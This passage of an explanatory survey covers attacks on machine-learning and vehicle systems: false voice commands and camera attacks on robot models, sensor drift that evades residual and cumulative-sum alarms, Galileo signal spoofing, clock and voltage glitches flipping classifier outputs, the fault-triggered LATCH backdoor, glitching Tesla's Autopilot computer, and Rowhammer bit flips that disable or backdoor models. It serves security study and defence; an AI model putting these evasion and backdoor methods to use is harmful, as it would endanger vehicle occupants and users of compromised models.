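| Blur from ultrasound | 31–83% | 1 of 10 |
| Noise in the microphone | 5–28% | 0 of 10 |
| False voice command | 57–92% | 9 of 10 |

The simulator figures for camera attacks come from the strongest of three attack levels. Lu and colleagues say the physical results closely match the simulation, but several of the results for pi0 are far worse. Ten trials is a small sample, and the real task differed from the simulated ones. Still, a model that succeeds at least 77% of the time would almost never fail nine trials out of ten, so simulation seems to understate the danger, at least for this model. The failures included dropped objects, collisions and grasping the wrong thing.

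The microphone attacks show that a second kind of input can help or harm. When noise replaced the spoken instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed seven of ten trials, presumably because it could infer the task from the scene. But it followed a false command to disregard the user and stay still, and completed no trials, while pi0 and pi0-fast each completed nine under the same attack. OpenVLA-OFT has an extra component that makes it follow instructions more closely, and Lu and colleagues think this made it more vulnerable.

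As a defence, Lu and colleagues retrained the models on data of which 30% contained simulated camera attacks. OpenVLA improved most. Its success rate on one task set under medium-strength blur rose from 0 to about 67%, while its success rate in normal operation fell by around three percentage points. But on the set with the longest tasks, it reached only 8% under the same blur and stayed at 0 against misaligned images. They report results for this defence only in the simulator, for medium-strength camera attacks of the six types included in the training data. These gains may not carry over to a physical robot, because the simulations predicted the real arm's behaviour badly.

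### Residuals and slow drift

A vehicle can also compare a sensor with its own recent past. If a car was in the middle of its lane a tenth of a second ago and was driving straight, it should still be close to the middle now. The residual is the difference between what a sensor reports, $y_t$, and what a model of the system predicted, $\hat{y}_t$:

$$r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$$

The simplest test raises an alarm when the size of the residual, $|r_t|$, exceeds a threshold. This catches sudden jumps, such as a ship that appears at an airport. The threshold can't be very low, because every sensor has some noise and a false alarm may stop the vehicle for no reason. (How far anyone can trust an alarm also depends on how rare attacks are.)

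A cumulative-sum alarm looks for small errors that persist. It keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + |r_t| - b)$$

Here $b$ is the residual that the designer tolerates at each step. Larger residuals raise the total $S_t$ and smaller ones lower it, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. A single moderate error has little effect, but a long series of them adds up.

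An attacker who knows the tolerance can stay just within it. Suppose a car updates its position ten times a second, and both the simple threshold and $b$ are 0.1 metres. The software doesn't fully trust either its prediction or the sensor, so it moves its estimate halfway from one to the other:

$$\hat{x}_t = \hat{y}_t + 0.5\,r_t$$

The attacker's first false reading is 0.1 metres too far to the left. The estimate shifts by 0.05 metres, and the next prediction starts from this shifted position. The attacker can now report a position 0.15 metres from the truth, because that is again only 0.1 metres from the prediction. Each update adds another 0.05 metres, so the estimate drifts by 0.5 metres per second and crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 7 seconds. The residual never exceeds 0.1 metres and the cumulative sum stays at zero, so neither alarm goes off. The car steers right to correct a drift that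 isn't real. It normally has less than a metre to the lane marking, so it would leave its lane within two seconds.

A stricter alarm slows this attack down. With $b = 0.06$ and $h = 1$ metre, the same false readings add 0.04 metres to the total at each step, and the alarm goes off after 2.6 seconds. But the attacker can avoid the alarm by keeping each residual at 0.06 metres. The estimate then drifts at 0.3 metres per second and takes almost 12 seconds to cross the lane. A designer can't reduce $b$ to zero, because ordinary errors would then set off the alarm.

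Adding up residuals with their signs helps because ordinary noise mostly cancels out, while the attacker's errors all point the same way and accumulate. However, a slipping wheel or a satellite signal reflected off a building can also cause errors in one direction for several seconds, and the alarm has to tolerate those.

Attacks of this kind also work on more realistic systems. Many vehicles combine their position sources with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weights each source by its estimated reliability instead of always moving halfway. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, satellite-navigation attacks often begin with tiny errors that grow over time, to get past such a filter. Using recorded driving data, Shen and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can wait until the filter gives satellite navigation more weight than usual, then push the estimated position off the road.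 On a real road, the attacker would have to spoof the signal continuously, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider the main difficulty.

Designers can apply the same idea to objects as well as positions. A real car can't jump sideways between two frames, and it blocks the lidar's view of whatever is behind it. Software can therefore flag an object that moves impossibly or has lidar points in the area it should block. To avoid these checks, an attacker needs much finer control over the false signal.

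### How many attacked sensors a system can tolerate

In the drift example, the car has only one source for its position. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many sources are enough. They describe a system by its state $x$, a list of numbers such as position and speed, and its sensor readings $y$:

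$$x^{(t+1)} = A x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C x^{(t)} + e^{(t)}$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and $C$ describes what each sensor measures. The attacker adds $e$ to the measurements, which is zero for sensors that aren't attacked and can take any value for those that are. The system has $p$ sensors, and a fixed but unknown set of up to $q$ of them is under attack.

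A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. For example, a sensor that measures only a vehicle's position can also be used to find its speed, because two readings in a row show how far the vehicle has moved. Fawzi and colleagues proved that software can recover the true state, whatever an attacker does to up to $q$ sensors, if and only if the system stays observable after any $2q$ sensors are removed.

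To see why it has to be $2q$, suppose that removing some set of $2q$ sensors makes the system unobservable. Then there are two states, say "left lane" and "right lane", for which all the remaining sensors give identical readings. Now suppose the removed sensors form two groups of $q$, and the first group reports the left lane while the second reports the right. The car could be in the left lane with the attacker controlling the second group, or in the right lane with the attacker controlling the first. Both cases produce the same data, so no software can tell which is true.

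The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two states both explain the data, each with at most $q$ false sensors. Setting aside every sensor that is false under either explanation removes at most $2q$ sensors, and the remaining ones fit both states. The system is still observable from these remaining sensors, so they determine a single state, and the two states must be the same.

This rules out recovery when half or more of the sensors are under attack. If $q$ is at least $p/2$, removing $2q$ sensors leaves none, and a system without sensors isn't observable. At best, a system can recover when one sensor out of three or four is attacked, or two out of five or six. If a car has two position sensors and one is attacked, it can detect that they disagree but can't identify which is wrong. It may still be able to slow down or stop safely. If an attacker makes both sensors report the same false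 position, as in the camera and lidar experiment, comparing them won't reveal the attack.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all systems reach this maximum, but the result is misleading for vehicles because "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary numbers, while real sensors measure particular things. Suppose a car has a satellite receiver, a gyroscope and a wheel-speed sensor. If the whole car were one metre further left, only the satellite receiver's readings would change. The car can't determine its absolute position without that receiver, so it can't tolerate even one attacked sensor. To tolerate one, it would need at least three independent sources for its position, such as satellite navigation, lidar matched to a map, and a camera that recognises landmarks.

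Extra sensors add little protection if the same attack can fool all of them. Three satellite receivers on the same roof all pick up the same counterfeit signal, and three identical gyroscopes all respond to the same sound. Some drone flight controllers, such as Pixhawk, therefore contain several motion sensors with different resonant frequencies.

The theorem assumes an exact linear model and readings without noise. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends this line of work to noisy sensors. Noise makes small errors ambiguous, which the drifting attacker exploits. The ideal method also requires a lot of computation, because it looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data, and with 20 sensors there are 15,504 ways to choose five. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the errors instead of the number of false sensors, but it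 can sometimes handle fewer attacked sensors. Neither method can directly determine whether an object in a camera image is a pedestrian, since no simple linear model describes how a neural network turns pixels into objects.

### Challenge-response sensing

Another approach is to detect a false signal at the sensor itself. Lidar, radar and some wheel sensors are active, meaning they emit a signal and measure what comes back. Such a sensor can change its signal unpredictably and check whether the response changes with it. For instance, it can briefly stop transmitting at a random moment. Any signal that still arrives must come from another source.

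*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) introduced PyCRA, a method of this kind. Its developers demonstrated it on magnetic encoders, which measure rotation, and on radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags. On the encoders, it detected attacks and helped the sensor keep working during them, and on the RFID tags it detected eavesdropping. The random timing and pulse fingerprinting of newer lidars follow a similar principle, and some radar designs randomly vary their frequency patterns.

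These methods rely on the attacker reacting too slowly. If the attacker's equipment detects the pause and stops transmitting before the sensor takes its next sample, the check misses the attack. Faster sampling makes this harder but costs more. An attacker can also sometimes succeed by brute force, as when rapid laser pulses got past lidar fingerprinting. The methods don't work for ordinary cameras and microphones, which emit no signal that could serve as a challenge. They also can't reveal a physical decoy, because a real sheet of metal reflects every variation of a radar signal correctly.

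### Authenticated satellite signals

A navigation satellite can sign what it broadcasts, although it can't respond to a challenge from every receiver. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, does this through its free Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite adds a code to its navigation message, which contains the satellite's orbit and clock data. Computing the correct code requires a key that Galileo keeps secret until a little after the broadcast. Once Galileo publishes the key, the receiver uses it to check the code. The receiver also checks that the key belongs to Galileo's official chain of keys, so users don't have to store any secrets.

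Once a key is public, anyone can use it to compute valid codes for false messages. A receiver must therefore be sure that a message arrived before its key became public, which requires a roughly correct clock that doesn't depend on the signal it is checking.

OSNMA has been operational since 24 July 2025. All newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). A tachograph records driving times, so drivers may have a reason to spoof their own vehicle's position. Romania requires authenticated positions on new patrol vessels, and one manufacturer has built OSNMA into a chip for small devices such as wearables. *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026), from the European Space Agency (ESA), explains that many existing receivers need only a software update to use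 OSNMA. ESA also tested receivers at an annual outdoor campaign in Norway, where they correctly distinguished genuine navigation messages from altered ones.

OSNMA, Galileo's authentication service, authenticates the content of a satellite's message but not its arrival time. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. The authentication codes remain valid, but the delay makes the satellite seem farther away than it is. *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, an announcement from the EU's space programme agency (EUSPA), acknowledges that OSNMA makes spoofing harder but doesn't prevent it. OSNMA also doesn't prevent jamming.

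The receiver's clock is another weak point. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes three attacks that first manipulate the receiver's time so that replayed or forged messages appear to arrive on schedule. The researchers used radio equipment to test the attacks on two commercial and two software-based receivers, all supporting OSNMA. Many earlier studies had used receivers without OSNMA, so it was unclear whether their attacks would work against the real service.

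Galileo is also preparing to authenticate the ranging signal, which receivers use to measure arrival times. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) reports that internal tests with an encrypted signal began on 3 December 2025, and that all Galileo satellites were due to transmit it within 2026. An attacker can't generate this signal in advance without the key. A receiver measures the signal, then checks it a little later against information that Galileo publishes. An attacker could still introduce a small delay by immediately retransmitting the genuine signal, and a receiver can only detect delays larger than the uncertainty of its clock.

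## How can a momentary physical disturbance change a model's answer?

A disturbance lasting a few billionths of a second can make a chip store a wrong number or skip a step of its program. Neural networks tolerate many such faults because one wrong value often makes little difference among thousands of correct ones. But a fault at a sensitive point, such as the final step of the computation, can change the answer completely.

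### Why a late signal becomes a wrong number

Inside a chip, registers hold numbers, and logic circuits between the registers compute new ones. At each tick of the clock, every register stores whatever value is at its input. The new value therefore has to arrive and settle before the tick. In another *SoK*, an introduction to fault injection, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the condition:

$$T_{\text{clock}} > t_{\text{register}} + t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}} - t_{\text{skew}}$$

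Here $T_{\text{clock}}$ is the time between ticks, $t_{\text{register}}$ is the time a register takes to output its stored value, and $t_{\text{logic}}$ is the time a signal takes to get through the slowest path in the logic. A register's input must also be steady for $t_{\text{setup}}$ before the tick. The last term accounts for the tick reaching two registers at slightly different moments.

Suppose the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, the first three delays are 1, 7 and 1 nanoseconds, and there is no skew. The signal needs 9 nanoseconds, which leaves 1 to spare. A clock glitch can make the next tick come after only 8 nanoseconds. Signals on the slowest paths have not arrived by then, so the registers at the ends of those paths store old values. If a register samples a signal halfway between 0 and 1, it can settle on either value.

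A voltage glitch slows down the logic without changing the clock, because transistors switch more slowly at a lower supply voltage. Liu and colleagues quote a formula for the delay of a simple gate, which gives a delay more than 50% longer at 0.8 volts than at 1 volt for a transistor that starts to conduct at 0.3 volts. In the example, the 7 nanoseconds become almost 11, and the signal arrives after the clock tick. Experiments have found that clock and voltage glitches produce identical faults, which supports the view that both work by making signals late. A mild glitch affects only the slowest paths and may corrupt a few bits, while a stronger one usually crashes the chip.

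An attacker can hold a small coil close to the chip and emit an electromagnetic pulse, which induces brief currents in the wiring underneath. These currents can delay signals or disturb a register just as it stores its value, and experiments suggest that both happen. A laser creates a current in the silicon that can flip a bit directly, without needing to delay any signals.

### Precision, cost and the chip's package

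A glitch affects every circuit on the same supply or clock line, so the attacker can choose when the fault occurs but has little control over where. Electromagnetic pulses and lasers let the attacker control both.

| Technique | What it disturbs | Must the attacker open the chip's package? | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | Everything on the same supply or clock line | No, but the attacker must connect to the circuit board | $50–600 |
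| Electromagnetic pulse | A small region under the coil | No | $4,000 to over $10,000 |
| Laser | As little as a single bit | Yes | $500 to over $50,000 |

Liu and colleagues estimated these prices and also cite a simple electromagnetic attack that costs about $10. Research laboratories spend more. *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) reports costs of about €30,000 for an electromagnetic set-up and about €100,000 for a laser set-up. The electromagnetic pulses worked only over about a thousandth of the chip's surface, and searching for that spot caused many freezes and restarts. The laser caused fewer crashes.

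How practical an attack is depends on how quickly it can be repeated as well as how often it succeeds. Liu and colleagues compare an attack that works 1% of the time and allows 10 attempts a minute with one that works 0.1% of the time and allows 1,000. The second succeeds sooner, after one minute on average instead of ten. Speed matters when the attacker can keep trying, for example with a stolen device on a bench, but much less if the fault has to hit one particular camera image.

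### Skipped instructions and corrupted numbers

A processor's instructions are stored as bits, so a fault can turn one instruction into another. If the new instruction does nothing useful, the processor has in effect skipped the original. By 2014, attackers had achieved such skips with clock glitches, voltage glitches and lasers. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) describes precise control over the replacement instruction as very difficult.

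In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) carried out the first physical fault attack on a neural network. They fired a laser at an opened 8-bit microcontroller, a small, cheap computer on a chip, while it computed activation functions, the simple functions that follow each weighted sum. One of these, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The laser made the processor skip a jump and run on into the code for negative sums, so it set a positive sum to zero too. Another, the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. There the laser removed a minus sign, which changed the output from $y$ to $1-y$.

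A single fault of this kind in the middle of a network rarely matters. Breier and colleagues simulated these faults in networks that recognise handwritten digits. To change more than half of the answers, an attacker had to disturb at least half of the neurons in the last hidden layer if those neurons used the sigmoid, and at least three quarters if they used ReLU. The same fault is far more harmful at the output. In *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied networks that choose between two classes and use a sigmoid for the final answer. Removing the minus sign from that sigmoid turns a 90% probability of "dog" into 10%, so every answer flips.

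A skipped instruction can also end a loop early. Gaine and colleagues tested this on a Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit microcontroller, running a small network that sorted pictures of clothing into ten types. The network's first layer runs 32 filters in sequence, each detecting a simple feature. An electromagnetic pulse made the processor skip the instruction to loop back for the next filter, so the remaining filters never ran. Stopping after the 17th filter made little difference, probably because the earlier filters had already detected most of the useful features. Stopping after the first reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing.

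When the loop ended at one of the first filters, the network often repeated its previous answer because the results for the previous picture were still in memory. In a face-recognition lock, this might let in a stranger who arrives just after an authorised person. The fault leaves no lasting trace, since the next picture overwrites the old results. Clearing the memory between pictures would prevent this error.

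The third possibility is a corrupted load, in which the processor reads or stores a learned number wrongly. Gaine and colleagues targeted biases, which are learned numbers that a network adds to its weighted sums, and used faults to replace one bias at a time with a much larger number. The network's correct answers on 100 test pictures fell from 77 to between 26 and 41 under laser attack and between 35 and 56 under electromagnetic attack, depending on the neuron. A fault in the first neuron's bias made the network answer "T-shirt" about half the time. In simulation, resetting any bias outside a plausible range restored the original accuracy. Other researchers have used lasers to corrupt weights as a microcontroller reads them from its flash memory, and Hommes and colleagues report that the same method has also been used to extract weights.

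### A glitch in the final step

Many classifiers end with a function called softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities. For a score $z_i$, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a network classifies an image of a stop sign and gives "speed limit" a score of 1, "stop" a score of 4 and "give way" a score of 2. The exponentials of these scores are about 2.7, 54.6 and 7.4, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 4%, 84% and 11%, so the answer is "stop".

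The program computes the exponentials in a loop and adds each one to a running total. Lee and colleagues used a clock glitch to end this loop after the first class. In the example, the total is then only 2.7, and the results for the other two classes keep their initial value of zero. Dividing by the total gives "speed limit" a probability of 100%. Fukuda and colleagues had shown the same attack on an 8-bit chip in 2022, and Lee and colleagues repeated it on a Cortex-M4 laboratory board. They timed the glitch from the chip's power consumption, whereas many experiments rely on the target's software to signal the right moment.

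One proposed check, that the probabilities add up to 100%, would miss this fault because 100%, 0% and 0% add up correctly. Counting how many times the loop has run would catch it.

The softmax attack always makes the model output the first class in the list. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) gained more control over the result on a reprogrammable chip that picks the class with the highest score. With a single clock glitch, they made the chip skip a class of their choice when comparing scores, and this worked 80–87% of the time. The attacker can thus make the network miss a stop sign but can't choose what it reports instead.

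### A commercial accelerator

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, the only finished product among the earlier targets, is a USB device for running neural networks. Its chip is much more powerful than a microcontroller. Bhasin, Jap and colleagues caused repeatable wrong classifications on it without knowing the chip's internal layout, which Intel has not published (*Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, 2025). They used several electromagnetic pulses in a row and a small network, and didn't examine how long the errors lasted. According to Hommes and colleagues, 21% of the injections succeeded.

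For *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) removed the stick's casing, ran three full-size image classifiers on it and applied a single pulse in each trial. When they applied the pulse at a sensitive spot they had found beforehand, accuracy collapsed in 18–31% of trials, depending on the network and the timing. It fell from over 70% to below 5% and stayed there until the computer reloaded the model. In 12 of the 22 collapses they recorded in detail, the network gave the same answer for every picture, much like the accelerator in the proton beam that kept outputting "bird".

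These collapses also happened when the pulse came before the first picture, while the loaded model was idle. The attacker therefore doesn't need to time the pulse to a particular moment of the computation, and checking the model only when it loads isn't enough. The stick kept returning answers without any error message. Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly giving it a test picture with a known answer and reloading the model if the answer is wrong. This will miss smaller errors that don't affect the test picture. In one of the networks, VGG-11, 16–23% of trials ended with such a smaller loss of accuracy.

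The percentages apply only to a carefully chosen spot. When the team applied pulses at 2,750 random positions while the model was idle, only three caused a clear collapse. Between 12% and 40% of the trials at the sensitive spot ended with the stick hanging or disconnecting, which a computer can easily detect. The team had only one stick and couldn't tell whether the pulses had corrupted weights, instructions or settings. They also didn't run an equally long series without pulses for comparison, although repeating a test on another day gave almost identical results.

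### LATCH, a backdoor that only a fault can trigger

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger is usually something in the input, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Earlier attacks used hardware faults to plant the backdoor. *FooBaR* (2021) does this during training, and others use Rowhammer to do it in a finished model. In LATCH, which Hommes and colleagues presented in July 2026, the fault is the trigger. It creates a wrong number inside the network that activates the backdoor, and the image stays unchanged.

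The attacker first buys a board with the same chip as the target and looks for a fault that reliably changes one byte to a known value. In one test, the researchers disturbed the instruction that copies a pixel of an image into a register. The register held the previous pixel's value, 54, and should have received 73, but it ended up containing 0. Skipping the instruction would have left the 54 in place, so the fault had corrupted the number, and it did so predictably.

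The attacker then plants the backdoor before the victim installs the model. One way is to poison the training data. In 10% of the training examples, Hommes and colleagues set a single activation to the value that the fault would produce and changed the label to their target class, so the network learned to associate that value with that class. The attacker can instead edit weights in the later layers, without any training data, so that a high value at the chosen position strongly raises the score of the target class. In both versions the network works almost normally until the fault occurs.

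The tests used small 8-bit networks on Cortex-M4 laboratory boards. Some networks recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and others sorted small colour pictures from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The table shows how often an attempt produced the intended fault.

| Network and place of the fault | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, input image | 34.3% | 32.2% |
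| Digits, first layer | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Digits, second layer | 17.8% | 100% |
| Digits, a single instruction in the second layer | 13.0% | Not reported |
| Colour pictures, second layer | 5.8% | 100% |

Once the right fault occurred, the backdoor produced the target class every time, so the success of an attempt depends on causing that fault. At a success rate of 5.8%, an attacker needs about 17 attempts on average. In the tests on a single instruction, half of the first successes came within six attempts. But each success changes only one answer. An electromagnetic attack on a camera that processes a stream of images would leave most frames correct, and tracking software could ignore an occasional wrong one. The voltage glitches, which worked almost every time, would be more dangerous against such a camera, but Hommes and colleagues tested only separate images, and their voltage glitches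 required a connection to the board.

Hommes and colleagues also tested four standard methods for finding backdoors. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to images that would push them all into one class. STRIP blends an incoming image with others and flags it as suspicious if the answer stays the same. Activation Clustering looks for unusual groups among the activations, and ABS stimulates individual neurons to check whether any one controls the answer.

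| Where the trigger acts | Methods that detected it in the digit network | Methods that detected it in the colour-picture network |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| First layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Second layer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Detection gets worse because most of these methods look for a trigger in the image, and there may be no change to the image that matches a fault in the second layer. When the researchers adapted STRIP by injecting the fault during its check, it found the backdoor almost every time but also rejected nearly all harmless images. The detection results seem to cover only backdoors created by poisoning the training data. Creating the backdoor by editing weights involves setting whole groups of them to zero or to the largest possible value, which someone inspecting the weights might notice.

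LATCH requires access to the model before deployment, a copy of the board to practise on, and later physical access to the victim's device. Hommes and colleagues also added signals to the target's program that marked when to inject the fault. They argue that an attacker could find this moment from the chip's emissions instead, but leave testing this to future work. The networks they attacked were small, and the attack may be harder on a large chip that performs many operations at once. As a defence, they propose repeating vulnerable operations with different random numbers and comparing the results, which catches single faults but slows the computation.

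### Breaking into Tesla's Autopilot computer

An attacker can also use a glitch to get past a device's security checks without disturbing the neural network. Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin and an independent colleague did this to the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot. They presented an attack on an earlier version of the computer at a hacker conference in 2023. According to the talk's abstract, CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the attack gave them full control of the system, including access to its code, user data and a key it uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. In a later talk, *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe the attack on the next version, Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023.

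When the computer starts, it checks that Tesla has signed its software. A small program built permanently into the processor first compares the fingerprint of a certificate in a separate memory chip with a stored fingerprint. If they match, the processor uses the certificate to check the next piece of software, which checks the one after it, and so on. The researchers replaced the certificate with their own and briefly lowered the supply voltage during the comparison, which made the processor accept their certificate and then the software they had signed. Werling had explained the principle after an earlier attack on Tesla's entertainment system. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* quotes him as saying that the processor "has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code."

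The attack on Hardware 4 succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or about once in 206. The equipment made about 33 attempts a second, so a success took about six seconds on average. These figures come from a single chip, on a board that the researchers had taken out of normal use and removed components from. The researchers found no new protection against glitches compared with the previous version.

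An attacker breaking in this way can restart the computer as often as necessary, and one success is enough to run their own software. A fault meant to alter a single answer would instead have to hit the right computation while the car is moving, and its effect might disappear with the next image. Kühnapfel and colleagues don't report changing any driving decision with a glitch.

The break-in can still help someone attack other cars. Tesla encrypts the network's weights and decrypts them only in protected memory inside the accelerator. But the key for the weights passes through the memory of another processor on the chip, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the secrets an attacker can extract. The chip's root key seems to be safe. The researchers also point out that outsiders with access to the system could investigate crashes and privacy violations, and search for images that fool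 the network and might also fool other Teslas.

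## How can a few flipped bits in memory disable or redirect a model?

A flipped bit can disable a model by turning a small weight into a huge one that dominates every sum that uses it. Redirecting a model to give an answer the attacker chose requires choosing the bits more carefully, though one flip is sometimes enough. Most glitches and laser pulses disturb a single computation, whereas a flipped weight stays wrong until the model is reloaded. An attacker using Rowhammer doesn't have to be near the machine.

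### The same flip in three number formats

Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight adds 128 to its exponent, so a weight of 0.5, or $2^{-1}$, becomes $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. The standard 16-bit format has five exponent bits instead of eight. There the flip adds only 16, and 0.5 becomes $2^{15}$, or 32,768. That is far smaller, but still tens of thousands of times larger than an ordinary weight. (Developers of large language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps all eight exponent bits, so there the flip gives 1.7 × 10³⁸ again.)

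Flipping the top bit of a weight stored as an 8-bit integer changes it by only 128 steps. For example, 5 becomes −123, and if one step is worth 0.004, the weight goes from 0.02 to about −0.49. An attacker therefore needs several flips against an 8-bit model, and each has to hit a weight where an error of this size matters.

### Finding the harmful bits

Such weights are rare. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues flipped up to 64 random bits in each of ten 8-bit models, and for most of the models median accuracy hardly changed (*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, 2026). Yan, Qiu and Zhang estimate that attackers can usefully target less than 0.01% of bits (*ObfusBFA*, 2025).

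An attacker who has a copy of the model can find these bits with the same mathematics that developers use for training. The loss $L$ measures how wrong a model's answers are on a set of examples. The gradient $g$ of a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. If a flip changes the weight by $\Delta w$, the loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx g\,\Delta w$$

Flipping the top bit of the stored integer 5 changes the weight by −0.512. If the gradient is −2, the loss rises by about 1, which is a lot for a single weight. If the gradient is −0.01, it rises by only 0.005. Developers use gradients during training to lower the loss, and the attacker uses them to find flips that raise it. Multiplying the gradient by the change in the weight is accurate only for small changes, so a search program measures the true effect of the most promising flips and keeps the one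 that raises the loss most. It then repeats the calculation, because each flip alters the gradients of the other weights.

In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan used this kind of search on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 93 million bits of 8-bit weights. Flipping 13 of those bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among its 1,000 categories. They flipped the bits in software rather than by attacking memory chips. DeepHammer later used Rowhammer to flip bits selected by such a search in real memory.

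An attacker can also flip bits in the code that runs a network. Yan and colleagues took OpenBLAS, a widely used mathematics library, and reversed each of its 154,554 conditional jumps in turn. Only 85 of these changes reduced the accuracy of an image classifier, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. Harmful bits are rare in code too, but several programs may share one copy of a library. In their FrameFlip attack, a single flipped bit in such a library can disrupt every model that relies on it. Checking the weights wouldn't reveal this, because they remain correct.

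### How a program flips someone else's bits

A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds in the DDR4 memory of ordinary computers. Reading any data activates the whole row that contains it, and each activation makes the neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates a row often enough before the next refresh, weak cells next to it lose so much charge that their bits flip. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite laboratory measurements in which flipping bits took 139,000 activations in older DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in the low-power memory of phones.

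Processors and operating systems stop programs from reading or writing each other's data. Rowhammer gets around this protection because the attacker's program only reads its own data, but does so very often. These repeated reads flip bits in the next row of memory, which may hold another user's data. On a rented server, this could be another customer's model.

Memory makers have responded with Target Row Refresh, a circuit meant to detect rows that are activated unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at once, so attackers also activate many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the rows used in the attack.

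Rowhammer gives an attacker much less control over which bits flip than a simulation does. Each memory chip has its own pattern of weak cells, and a weak cell tends to flip in only one direction. Any floating-point weight smaller than 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit, so only a cell that flips from 0 to 1 can make it huge. An attacker therefore has to find suitable cells in advance by testing memory allocated to them, and then get the operating system to store the victim's weights in those cells.

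### Backdoors tailored to a memory chip

An attacker planting a backdoor has to leave the model's ordinary answers intact, so they can't turn a weight into 10³⁸, but one smaller change can be enough. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a weight of 0.03 connects a neuron to the class "speed limit". Flipping one of the weight's lower exponent bits multiplies it by 16, to 0.48. For ordinary images the neuron's activation is 0.2, so it now adds about 0.1 to the score for "speed limit", which rarely matters. But the attacker also designs a pattern that raises the activation to 20 whenever it appears in an image. The neuron then adds 9.6, enough to decide the answer.

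The number of flips needed for a backdoor has fallen quickly. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among early methods, TBT needed 84 flips and ProFlip needed 12 for ResNet-20, a small image classifier. OneFlip (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) needs one flip in a model with 32-bit floating-point weights.

It is hard to flip even one chosen bit without changing others. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable. The operating system allocates memory in pages of 32,768 bits, so an average page would contain about 16 vulnerable cells, and perhaps half of them would flip, depending on the data stored there. An attacker who hammers the page to change one bit may therefore change several others, and an accidental flip in a weight's exponent can ruin the whole model.

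ROBBIN takes these unwanted flips into account. The attacker first maps the weak cells in the victim's memory. A program then tries different ways of placing parts of the model on memory pages and calculates the combined effect of all the flips that would occur in each arrangement. It keeps the arrangements that strengthen the backdoor without reducing ordinary accuracy too much. On three DDR4 chips, the backdoor worked close to 90% of the time, and the models still classified more than 83% of ordinary pictures correctly. Roy and colleagues tested both 32-bit and 8-bit weights, but only on two networks that sort small pictures into ten classes.

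The attacker needs a copy of the weights and a map of the particular chip, so ROBBIN is best suited to attacking a service that runs a publicly available model on the same server for a long time. Moving the model to a different machine would make the map useless.

### An attack without knowledge of the weights

Keeping the weights secret would stop an attacker from calculating gradients. Abumandour and colleagues designed CoarseHammer, an attack that doesn't need gradients. Models described as 8-bit usually contain some numbers in more precise formats, and CoarseHammer exploits this.

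Biases are an example. A network adds up many products of 8-bit numbers, and the total would soon exceed the 8-bit range, so the program keeps it as a 32-bit integer. The bias added to this total is also a 32-bit integer, which developers accept because biases take up very little space. But if one step of a bias is worth 0.0001, flipping its second-highest bit changes it by $0.0001 \times 2^{30}$, or about 107,000. The 128-step limit that protects the weights doesn't apply. In language models, the corresponding weak points are mainly normalization weights, which keep activations within a workable range and often remain in floating point.

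In ResNet18, one random flip among these high-precision numbers reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a random flip among the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero. Because flipping any of many bits works, the attacker needs to know only the network's structure, not its contents. Earlier research has shown how to infer that structure from timing or from a model's public interface.

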